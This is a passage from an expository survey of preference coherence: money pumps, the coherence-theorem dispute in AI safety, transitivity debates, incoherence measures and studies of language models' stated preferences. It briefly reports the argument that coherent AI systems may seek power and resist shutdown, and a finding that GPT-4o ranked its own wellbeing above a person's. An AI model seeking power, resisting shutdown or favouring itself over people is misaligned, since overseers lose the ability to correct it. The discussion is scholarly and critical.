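4. She can keep the egg, or swap it for the album less $1.

At step 4 she might choose either option, so if she continues past step 3, she might end up with the album less $1 when she could have had the album without losing $1. If she is cautious, she takes the album at step 3. So at step 2 she is choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and might choose either. If she continues past step 1, then, she risks losing $2, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she pays the $1, although she could have kept the egg for free.

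Thornley's policy works here too. If she refuses to pay $1 at step 1, the policy rules out paying $2 at step 2. If she turns down the album at step 3, it rules out taking the album less $1 at step 4. Gustafsson objects that options she no longer has should not affect what she chooses now. At step 4 she has no preference between the two remaining options, so he sees nothing irrational about taking the album less $1.

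He may be right about that, but following the policy doesn't look irrational either. To predict how a capable agent will behave, it is enough to know that the agent could follow the policy, which would protect it without requiring it to do anything it disprefers. Preferential gaps are therefore much easier to defend against money pumps than cycles are, since a traveller with cyclic preferences would often have to act against them to follow the same policy.

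### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley was responding to an argument that has been popular in AI safety, which he traces to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. Its proponents claim that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it acts as if it is maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Proponents expect advanced AI systems to avoid dominated strategies, and conclude that these systems will act as expected-utility maximizers. Some writers then argue that such systems are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

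According to Thornley, no theorem shows that an agent who violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Their theorem does not mention dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they place no conditions on preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson argues for all four conditions, but his arguments rely on further assumptions about rationality, so they are not theorems.

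A critic replied to Thornley's post with a small theorem in the comments. Suppose we know how much an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, where a negative amount means it would have to be paid. Suppose also that these prices never add up to a positive total over a series of moves that ends where it began. Then, if the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must require payment to move from 3 back to 1. Otherwise, the three moves would form a money pump.

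Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes a price for every move and therefore assumes completeness, as the critic had acknowledged. The critic thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that people describing a theorem in ordinary English cannot be expected to list all its assumptions. By the end, they agreed on what the mathematics shows and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

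Thornley is right that avoiding dominated strategies does not by itself make an agent an expected-utility maximizer, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid them too. This is the point that matters most for predicting AI behaviour. His argument is weaker as a defence of cyclic preferences, since Gustafsson's case against them does not depend on completeness. The critic also thought that coherence arguments alone cannot show that AI is dangerous, and that people who expect AI systems to pursue goals need separate reasons to expect this.

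### How finely to describe the options

Even the case against cycles depends on how we describe the options. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses Broome's example of this problem. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle, but they also seem reasonable.

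The natural reply is that he has four options in mind:

- Staying at home without being a coward ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ staying at home and being a coward.

This list contains no cycle. Unfortunately, the same method removes every cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can divide A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Her preferences are then:

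- A when the alternative is B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A when the alternative is C.

If we can always treat an option as a different one when its alternative changes, transitivity rules nothing out. Filipović gives the example of Herb, who wants only a high return on his investments. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available. Almost everyone would call this irrational. But if "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" counts as a separate option, Herb's preferences satisfy transitivity, just as Maurice's do.

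Broome concludes that transitivity needs a rule about which differences may matter. He proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice can distinguish the two ways of staying at home if cowardice really makes one of them worse, but Herb cannot distinguish the two purchases of Fiat shares if he has no good reason to care which other shares were on offer.

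This is a problem for a popular view of rationality, the moderate Humean view, named after David Hume. It holds that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) argues that this position is unstable. To call a combination irrational, the moderate Humean has to say that certain differences between options do not justify a preference, and this means criticizing single preferences after all.

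Gustafsson accepts a rule like Broome's, and his money-pump arguments depend on one. Without it, the traveller could say that she prefers the mountains to "the coast after paying a fee I could have avoided", even though she prefers the coast minus the fee to the mountains when nothing else is at stake. She would then refuse to pay at the start. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been exploited. That may be true, but it is a claim about what matters, and it does not follow from the conditions on preference.

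It is hard to say exactly which differences justify a preference. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to go mountaineering. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to divide "staying at home" into two options, it is unclear why Herb's hatred is not. If it is not good enough, we need to explain why cowardice is. Filipović suggests giving up these finer descriptions and requiring transitivity only in some areas of life. We could then criticize Herb without criticizing Maurice, but deciding where to require transitivity seems about as hard as deciding which differences matter.

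Broome's argument also applies to the AI model that always picks the first option. Its choices are consistent if we describe the options by their position. Researchers who count its reversals as incoherent assume that order should not matter, which is usually sensible but does not follow from transitivity.

### Whether "better than" must be transitive

There may be a simpler case against cycles if value judgments are beliefs about what is better than what. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C, and he thinks the same holds for every comparative. On this view, if the traveller's preferences were beliefs about which holiday is better, they would be inconsistent whether or not anyone could make money from her. The argument does not directly apply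 to preferences, since Broome leaves open whether people should prefer what is better.

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have given examples in which "better than" seems not to be transitive. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, describes one of Rachels's examples. Life A contains a year of excruciating agony, and life B contains two years of slightly less intense pain. With each further life, the duration doubles and the pain becomes slightly less intense, until life Z contains more than 33 million years of pain no worse than a hangnail. The lives are equally long and otherwise alike. To many people, each life seems better than the next, since a slight reduction in intensity does not make up for twice the duration, yet Z seems better than A.

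According to a review of his book *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin argues only that we *might* have to give up transitivity. He replies to Broome that one sense of "better than" may be transitive by definition, while another, which refers to an important relation between outcomes, need not be. This is a fair reply to an argument from language alone, because even if the word "better" requires transitivity, we can still ask whether the reasons for choosing one life over another follow the same pattern.

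Nebel therefore argues against Rachels and Temkin without assuming transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to every life in the series, which he supposes is just enough to make A neutral overall. (Readers who disagree can change the number.) He also assumes that anything worse than something bad is itself bad. Then:

1. A is not bad, because we designed it to be neutral.
2. Some later life is bad. D, for example, has eight years of severe pain.
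3. E seems worse than D, so E is bad. F seems worse than E, so F is bad, and so on to Z.
4. A seems worse than Z, so A is bad, which contradicts line 1.

Someone who trusts all the comparisons must therefore accept that a life can be worse than a bad life without being bad, or deny that any of these lives is bad. It is easier to believe that one of the original comparisons is mistaken, though Nebel is not sure which. He tentatively compares the series to the puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain of sand never seems to matter but taking away all of them does.

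Nebel's argument makes cycles of betterness hard to defend, but it does not explain why "better than" is transitive. The usual explanation is that an option's value does not depend on what we compare it with. Muñoz argues in *Sources of Transitivity* that this is not enough, because transitivity can fail even with fixed values if they have several dimensions that do not simply add up. The intensity and duration of pain might be such dimensions.

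### Wanting something and wanting its opposite

Sometimes a person seems to have contradictory desires about a single thing. Someone who receives an invitation to a school reunion may want to go, because she misses her friends, and also want not to go, because she dreads the questions about her career. On one view, this is as bad as believing a contradiction, since in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction:

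1. She prefers going to not going.
2. She prefers not going to going.
3. So, from line 2, she does not prefer going to not going.
4. From line 1, either she prefers going to not going, or she wants to burn down the school.
5. So, from lines 3 and 4, she wants to burn down the school.

The argument reaches an absurd conclusion because it uses "prefer" in two senses. If "prefer" means strict preference, lines 1 and 2 cannot both be true, since strictly preferring one option excludes strictly preferring the other, and we would have described her wrongly. If "prefer" only means that something attracts her to an option, lines 1 and 2 can both be true, but line 3 does not follow, because she can want to stay away and still want to go. We therefore don't need to change the logic so that the step to line 5 fails when preferences conflict.

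So we can infer very little from her mixed feelings. She cannot get everything she wants, because nobody can both go to a reunion and not go. Williams's man was merely unlucky, since he could have had both his drink and his comfortable seat if the drinks had been closer. Even so, she hasn't made a mistake, because both desires respond to something real about the evening. After weighing them, she may strictly prefer one option, be indifferent, or have a preference gap. A single forced choice cannot distinguish these, because she has to name an option in every case.

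## How incoherence in choices is measured

No choice is incoherent by itself, so researchers collect many choices and measure how far they are from a pattern that a coherent chooser could have produced. Researchers define that distance in several ways, and the same choices can score very differently depending on the definition.

### Guaranteed losses from probabilities

Beliefs provide the simplest case. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't, and treats her credences as fair prices for bets. She will pay $0.30 for a ticket worth $0.50 if it rains, and $0.25 for a ticket worth $0.50 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so she spends $0.55 to get back $0.50 and loses $0.05 whether or not it rains.

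The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, turns this kind of loss into a general measure. Let p_i be a person's credence in event i, and let b_i be the stake that an opponent puts on that event, which is negative if he bets against it. The sure loss is the largest profit that the opponent can guarantee when the sizes of his stakes add up to at most 1:

L = max over stakes of (min over outcomes of Σ b_i(1_i − p_i)), where Σ|b_i| ≤ 1

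Here 1_i equals 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the opponent's best stakes are −0.5 on rain and −0.5 on no rain, and L is 0.05. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that L is zero exactly when some probability measure fits all the credences. A computer can calculate L without data on whether it rained, but it needs the logical relations between the events.

L measures coherence, not accuracy, so someone who is 90% confident that it will rain in the desert tomorrow and 10% confident that it won't has a sure loss of zero. L does not depend on how often a person makes the same mistake. If, for each of a hundred unrelated events, she has credence 0.6 that it will happen and 0.5 that it won't, L is still 0.05, because the opponent has to divide the same total stake among the events.

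### Counting cyclic triples

In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring incoherence in preferences by counting the sets of three options that form a cycle. Suppose the traveller from the previous section now compares five holidays, choosing one from every possible pair.

| Holiday | Chosen over | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Island | Coast, mountains, lakes, city | 4 |
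| Coast | Mountains, lakes | 2 |
| Mountains | Lakes, city | 2 |
| Lakes | City | 1 |
| City | Coast | 1 |

Nobody has to search for the cycles, because the numbers of wins determine how many there are. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the formula for n options, where s_i is the number of wins for option i:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triples. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two, and an option with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. For the traveller, T = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2. One of her cycles is coast, mountains, city, and the other is coast, lakes, city.

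The largest possible T is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even, so for five options it is 5. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of T to this maximum, so the traveller scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

That is close to what coin flips would produce. Three answers about three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of triples should be cyclic by chance. With five options, that means an average of 2.5 cyclic triples and a coefficient of 0.5. The coefficient expected by chance is 0.75 for three options and about 0.09 for thirty, so a coefficient of 0.6 would be much further above chance with thirty holidays than with five. The share of cyclic triples, 20% for the traveller, is easier to compare across studies because its chance level is always 25%.

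One mistaken choice can create several cyclic triples, so the number of triples is not the number of mistakes. Both of the traveller's cycles include her choice of the city over the coast. Reversing that choice would remove both cycles and raise her coefficient from 0.6 to 1.

A perfect coefficient does not show that a chooser has stable preferences, either. Pokharel and colleagues imagine a method that picks a ranking at random on each run and answers every question according to it. It never produces a cycle, but its ranking changes from run to run. They therefore recommend also comparing rankings between runs with Kendall's τ, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings place in the same order, subtracts the number they place in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Position bias can also go unnoticed. If a researcher always lists options alphabetically,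 a model that always picks the first one will appear to have perfectly transitive preferences that follow alphabetical order.

The coefficient also often fails to detect a few real cycles among many options. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated ten comparisons of each pair among thirty options, with a cyclic pattern built from only two triples. A test that counted cyclic triples detected the pattern in 7.8% of simulations. Their test, which uses how strongly one option beats another and pools information from all pairs, detected it in 81.8%.

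### Choices from budgets

A cyclic triple has no size. The traveller may strongly prefer the city to the coast or barely care. Economists get some information about size by studying how people spend a budget at different prices. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two purchases, which looks like this when multiplied by ten:

| | Apple price | Pear price | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
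|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 apples, 8 pears | 10 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10 apples | 10 | 8 |

On Monday the shopper bought the mixed basket when she could have afforded Tuesday's basket with money to spare, so her choice reveals a preference for the mixed basket. On Tuesday she bought only apples when she could have afforded the mixed basket, also with money to spare. That reveals the opposite preference, so her two choices form a cycle.

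The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles. Under GARP, if a chain of purchases reveals that someone likes basket X at least as much as basket Y, she must not buy Y when X costs strictly less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them, meaning that each basket bought had the highest utility the buyer could afford. If any reasonable utility function does this, so does one that is continuous, always increases with more goods and has diminishing returns.

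Afriat's theorem suits experiments because it applies to a finite list of choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions cover every gamble a person might face, and no finite set of answers can test some of these conditions, such as continuity. According to Andrews, purchases that satisfy GARP have passed every test of utility maximization that those data allow. Those tests may still be easy to pass. The shopper could contradict herself only because each day's basket was affordable on the other day. If only her budget had grown and prices had stayed the same, no pair of purchases that used up the whole budget could have violated GARP.

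Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly purchases violate GARP. For a given number e between 0 and 1, a basket counts as rejected only if it cost at most e times what the person spent. Lowering e first discards the comparisons in which the two baskets were closest in cost. The index is the highest e at which no violation remains, or the limit of such values if there is no highest one. Tuesday's rejected basket cost 80% of what the shopper spent, so her cycle disappears once e falls below 0.8, and her index is 0.8.

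Many empirical papers would say that she wasted 20% of her money. Echenique objects that waste means she could have reached the same goal for less, and no utility function fits her choices, so her goal is unclear. If she just wanted to own both baskets, she could have bought each on the other day for a total of 13 instead of 20, saving 35%. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) calls the index the most widely used one and defends it with a more careful interpretation in terms of cost efficiency. On this kind of reading, an index of 0.8 means roughly that there is a utility function for which she could never have found a better basket while spending 20% less. This claim is sensible but weaker than the claim about waste.

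Echenique's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the index depends on the worst cycle, and one odd purchase can be enough to create it. In Echenique's example, Alice makes nine purchases out of ten with one set of preferences and the tenth with another, while Bob switches between the same two sets every time. Alice is clearly more stable, but both have an index of 0.8. Andrews points out that the index can also equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. He proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this technical problem, provided that the chooser always spends the whole budget and bases each choice only on current prices and income.

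The main alternative measures how much money someone could extract from a cycle. For each purchase in the cycle, take the amount spent and subtract what the next basket in the cycle would have cost at the same prices. The money pump index adds up these differences and divides by total spending:

Money pump index = Σ(amount spent − cost of next basket) / Σ(amount spent)

For the shopper, this measure is (5 + 2)/20, or 35%, the same as the saving from swapping the days. Unlike Afriat's index, it is positive whenever there is a violation.

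With more purchases there are usually several cycles, and researchers often average the index over them. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example of three purchases that contain three cycles, with indices of 25%, 12.5% and 20% and a mean of 19.2%. Averaging is much harder for long lists, since 25 purchases have more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Calculating the exact mean is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large data set. Kader estimates it from random samples of cycles.

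The mean covers only the cycles that violate GARP, so someone with one bad cycle and someone with thousands can have the same score. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes the minimum cost index, which avoids this problem by measuring the average cost of the comparisons that one would have to delete to remove every cycle. It therefore reflects both the number and size of violations. Andrews also notes that the money pump index can jump when a choice changes only slightly, which makes it awkward to use in training AI models.

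### Scores for choices that vary

All these measures of preference assume that a person always gives the same answer to a given question. People and language models often answer the same question differently from one occasion to the next, so researchers also use statistical models that predict how often one option will be chosen over another.

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in which each option has an average value, but the value a person perceives varies around that average from trial to trial. The person picks whichever option seems better at the time. In the simplest version, the variation follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ for every option and is independent between options. The probability that x beats y is then Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/(σ√2)), where μ_x and μ_y are the averages and Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given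 value.

The Bradley-Terry model is similar but easier to calculate. Each option gets a positive score w, and:

P(x beats y) = w_x / (w_x + w_y)

If the coast, the mountains and the city have scores of 4, 2 and 1, the coast beats the mountains two-thirds of the time, and the mountains beat the city equally often. The coast must then beat the city four-fifths of the time, because the two odds of 2 to 1 multiply to give 4 to 1. This requirement is much stronger than transitivity.

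Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the way language models choose words is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. A language model gives every possible next word (or part of a word) a number and converts these numbers into probabilities. When it has to answer "A" or "B", the probability of "A" depends on the difference between the two answers' numbers, just as in the Bradley-Terry model it depends on the difference between the logarithms of the scores. But the Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each holiday keeps the same score whatever it is compared with. The way language models produce text does not guarantee this, so a holiday could have a high number in one question and a low one in the next.

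Fitting such a model to someone's choices cannot show that she has no cycles, because the model rules them out. If the traveller always follows her original cycle of three holidays, each holiday beats one of the others and loses to the other. The best-fitting scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts that she will choose each holiday in a pair half the time, as if she were indifferent, even though she always makes the same choice from each pair.

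Researchers check the fit by measuring held-out accuracy. They leave out some of the pairs, estimate scores from the rest, and count how many of the missing choices the scores predict. If the scores do no better than guessing, as they would for the traveller, the choices may be inconsistent, but they may also come from a person who is indifferent between the options, which is not a mistake.

A ranking can predict most choices correctly and still get many close ones wrong. Suppose someone ranks a hundred options and follows the ranking except between neighbours, where she always chooses the lower-ranked option. She reverses 99 of 4,950 pairs, so the ranking predicts 98% of her choices. Yet every three consecutive options form a cycle. For example, she chooses the first over the third, the third over the second, and the second over the first. The accuracy is high because most pairs are far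 apart in the ranking and easy to predict. If she chose only between neighbours, the ranking would be wrong every time.

Ajayi and colleagues use held-out prediction alongside a stricter test. They write seven versions of an option, from least to most attractive, and measure how often each one beats a fixed alternative. The strict test fails if any version wins less often than a less attractive one. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fit a rising curve almost perfectly, but they fail the strict test because the fifth version does worse than the fourth. This test may be too strict, since with twenty trials per version a single answer can cause a failure. Prediction can also look better than it should, because some alternatives are easy for any version to beat. To allow for this, they shuffle the labels on the versions, refit the model 200 times, and check whether the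 real labels predict better than the shuffled ones.

Pokharel and colleagues derive another way to recognize harmless slips. If options have scores evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, almost all cycles occur among options with similar scores. The share of triples that are cyclic then shrinks in proportion to 1/n² as the number of options, n, grows. If the share stays the same as researchers add options, such slips probably don't explain all the cycles.

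### Three tests of stochastic transitivity

Researchers can also test transitivity without assuming that options have scores. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses three such tests, each based on the probability that a chooser picks one option over another.

- The weak utility model requires a single order that the chooser follows at least half the time for every pair.
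- The high certainty model requires a single order that she follows at least nine times in ten for every pair.
- The general random utility model allows many orders. On each occasion she draws one at random and follows it, and the probabilities must match some such mixture.

Anyone whose choices fit the high certainty model also fits the weak utility model. Someone who fits the general random utility model may not, because a mixture of transitive orders need not have a transitive majority. For example, someone who follows the orders xyz, yzx and zxy equally often, with the best option written first, prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x two-thirds of the time each.

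| Order | x over y | y over z | z over x |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | Yes | Yes | No |
| yzx | No | Yes | Yes |
| zxy | Yes | No | Yes |
| How often | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose a person ranks x, y and z transitively on every occasion, but her ranking changes between occasions, so that she usually picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. The weak utility model requires a single order that matches her choices at least half the time for every pair. No order does, so she fails the model. *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (2023) describes the same pattern with three voters, which is the standard example of Condorcet's voting paradox.

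The opposite disagreement is also possible. Wasson and colleagues describe a chooser who always picks x over y, always picks y over z, and picks x over z half the time. The order xyz matches her choices at least half the time for every pair. But no mixture of orders can produce these choices, because if she always ranks x above y and y above z, she must also always rank x above z.

For up to five options, a mixture of orders can reproduce the choice probabilities if P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) is at most 1 for every three options in every arrangement. In the table, this sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which passes. A cycle with 70% majorities would give 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 and fail. With more than five options, this check is not sufficient. Wasson and colleagues compare seven moral principles, so they use a computer to search for a mixture of all 5,040 possible orders that reproduces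 the 21 probabilities.

The appropriate test depends on how the chooser should behave. An official who applies a fixed protocol should have a single preference order and rarely depart from it. A system that speaks for people with different values might reasonably draw on several orders. But neither the weak utility model nor the general random utility model requires firm preferences. Someone who flips a fair coin for every question chooses each option in a pair with probability one half, so she passes both. The high certainty model excludes her, but it also excludes anyone who is sensibly indifferent between two of the options.

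Averaging can also change the results. One traveller might always choose the coast over the mountains, the mountains over the city and the city over the coast, while another always makes the opposite choices. When their choices are averaged, each option in a pair is chosen half the time, which passes both of the weaker tests. Wasson and colleagues also show that averaging two sets of choices, each of which fits a single order, can produce a cycle. Because pooling answers can hide incoherence or create it, researchers should test each set separately before combining them.

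### Which answers to count

Before using any of these measures, researchers have to decide which answers belong to one chooser. For example, a language model might follow the order xyz when told to answer as a nurse, yzx as a lawyer and zxy as an accountant. The answers within each role are coherent, but pooling them across roles produces the cycle in the table. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, since it is not clear that answers in different roles should agree. But he counts it as a violation if the model changes its answer because a question has been reworded.

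This division is reasonable, but it does not follow from the mathematics. Someone has to judge whether a change in the prompt assigns a new role or only changes the wording, much as Broome needed a rule for which differences between options are allowed to matter. Consistency within fixed roles also reveals little about how consistently a model will behave for users who never give it a role.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Suppose a model answers "A" with probability 0.3, answers "B" with probability 0.1, and otherwise declines to choose. If researchers drop the refusals and rescale, the model appears to choose A 75% of the time, a fairly clear preference. Buchanan and Foster therefore report a completeness index, the total probability of the permitted answers. Here it is only 0.4, so the 75% is based on a minority of the model's answers. When the index is close to 1, dropping the other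 answers makes little difference.

Researchers must also decide how to handle ties, because Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient assumes that every comparison has a winner. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, shows that the formula does not work when ties are allowed. Four options can have at most two cyclic triples without ties, but with ties all four of their triples can be inconsistent. The formula would then give 1 − 4/2 = −1, although the coefficient is supposed to range from 0 to 1.

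Kułakowski counts a triple as inconsistent if it has two ties and one strict preference. The coffee drinker's preferences over one, two and three lumps of sugar have this pattern. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) instead measures how many sets of judgments contain a cycle of strict preferences and ignores ties, so the coffee drinker is consistent by that measure. If he has to choose one option from each pair and flips a coin when he can't taste a difference, his choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

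Kułakowski's rule also causes problems when people have gaps in their preferences, like the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If researchers record a tie between the album and the egg, and another between the album and the egg plus a dollar, they will count her as inconsistent, because she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. To avoid this, they need to let people answer "neither" as well as "equal".

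## Surveys of AI models' stated preferences

The simplest way to study a language model's preferences is to ask it many forced-choice questions and measure how consistent its answers are. The answers have no consequences, so these surveys measure stated preferences. Early studies were small. In 2023, for example, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to spend at different prices and tested whether its purchases satisfied GARP. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of outcomes and drew the much bolder conclusion that AI models have value systems.

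### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the model, such as "You receive a kayak" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". Others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. The researchers presented pairs of outcomes to 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and required the model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair twenty times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Zhou and Ackerman replicated the survey in 2026.

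To save money, the researchers asked about only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favouring pairs whose outcomes had few comparisons so far and seemed close in value. They then fitted a version of the Thurstone model that estimates an average value and an amount of variation for each outcome, or 1,000 numbers in all. They measured the model's accuracy on randomly chosen held-out pairs.

They ran the same procedure on a simulated model that answers at random. The table compares it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

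| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers that went to the more popular outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Logarithm of the probability of a cycle | −1.61 | −0.484 |

The random answers score above 50% on the second measure because twenty coin flips usually don't split evenly.

Mazeika and colleagues write that the probability of a cycle falls below 1% in the largest models, but their graph puts GPT-4o at about 2.5%, compared with about 33% for random answers. These percentages are converted from the graph's base-10 logarithms. (Natural logarithms would give 20% and 62%, and random answers could not produce that many cycles.) The random figure is higher than the 25% that coin flips should give, perhaps because of how the researchers handled ties, so the percentages may not be directly comparable with a plain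 count of cyclic triples.

The researchers describe coherence as emerging "with scale", but their graphs compare models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation between MMLU scores and held-out accuracy was 0.756. Models with higher scores also answered more decisively (correlation 0.873) and had fewer cycles (−0.787).

### Gambles, activations and open questions

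Expected utility is a harder test than consistent ranking because it also depends on how far apart the options are. Mazeika and colleagues offered models gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. The gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.874). The same pattern held, less strongly, when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election, where the possible outcomes were victories by particular candidates.

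This is good evidence that the fitted numbers capture more than a ranking. But a shrinking average error does not show that any model satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Their utilities also come from the risks someone would accept, while Thurstone utilities come from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another.

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from a model's activations when it read that outcome alone. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and a linear probe is a weighted sum of them. In the smallest model the probes did little better than chance, while in larger ones they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. So larger models contain information about how they will rank an outcome before they read the alternative. These results don't show that a model uses this information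 to choose, because a model that only recognized which outcomes people tend to like would contain much the same information.

Another test used open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This extends the result beyond "A" or "B" answers, but the test still measures only stated preferences.

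### What the rankings contained

The most widely quotable results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country, where N is the number of people:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many people from one country had the same utility as one person from another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

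These ratios are sensitive to the shape of the curves. If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second, so a ratio of ten requires a utility gap of 2.3 times a. If a were 0.2, that gap would be 0.46 on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. A modest but consistent tendency to favour one country can therefore produce a large ratio. The tendency may still be worrying, but "ten American lives for one Japanese life" makes it sound like a policy that the model has adopted.

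The researchers acknowledge a further problem with the wording of the outcomes. Each outcome describes an observation about the world, so its value depends on what the model already assumes. A model that thought cancer had already been cured might give little value to the observation that cancer has been cured.

More capable models also came closer to discounting future money hyperbolically, as people tend to. The researchers emphasize that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future. It also tends to make preferences change as time passes. Suppose someone divides the value of a payment by 1 plus the number of years until it arrives. She prefers $100 now to $150 in a year, since 100 is more than 75. But she prefers $150 in ten years to $100 in nine, since 13.6 is more than 10. If she keeps discounting this way, she will reverse that choice by the time the nine years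 are up. The survey only compared money now with money later, so it could not detect such reversals, which can make a model plan badly even if its ranking at any one time is coherent.

### Whether the values belong to the model

Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of utilities predicts most of a model's stated choices, and does so better for more capable models. They sometimes draw a much stronger conclusion. In a figure in the conference version, they summarize their finding as "AIs are acquiring their own goals and values". Their experiments support the more modest description they give elsewhere, that utilities are a way to test whether a model's answers fit any coherent ranking.

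One of their experiments shows why the stronger claim needs more evidence. They told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Presumably the model does not hold all these politicians' values. If it can play many characters with different rankings, its default answers may also come from a character it is playing.

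Training can also change the ranking. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly and trained a smaller Llama model on about 10,000 of its choices. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The original ranking can still be real, since people's values change too, but this result is a reason to be careful about calling it the model's "own". The default ranking matters because it belongs to the character that most users meet, but this does not show that the model has goals apart from that character.

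### Testing the conditions one at a time

A good overall fit can hide violations of particular conditions. Tak and colleagues therefore tested models on each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and calculated the share of decisions that complied. Models that reasoned before answering consistently did better than models that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, so economists should not assume these models have coherent preferences.

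Reasoning may help simply because it lets a model calculate average payoffs. Offered a choice between $5 and a 10% chance of $100, a model that reasons can work out that the gamble is worth $10 on average and take it. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, usually chose the option with the higher average payoff. Anyone who always chooses this way will satisfy all four conditions. The model's coherence then comes from arithmetic and the assumption that more money is better, so it is weak evidence of how the model would rank outcomes that have no price.

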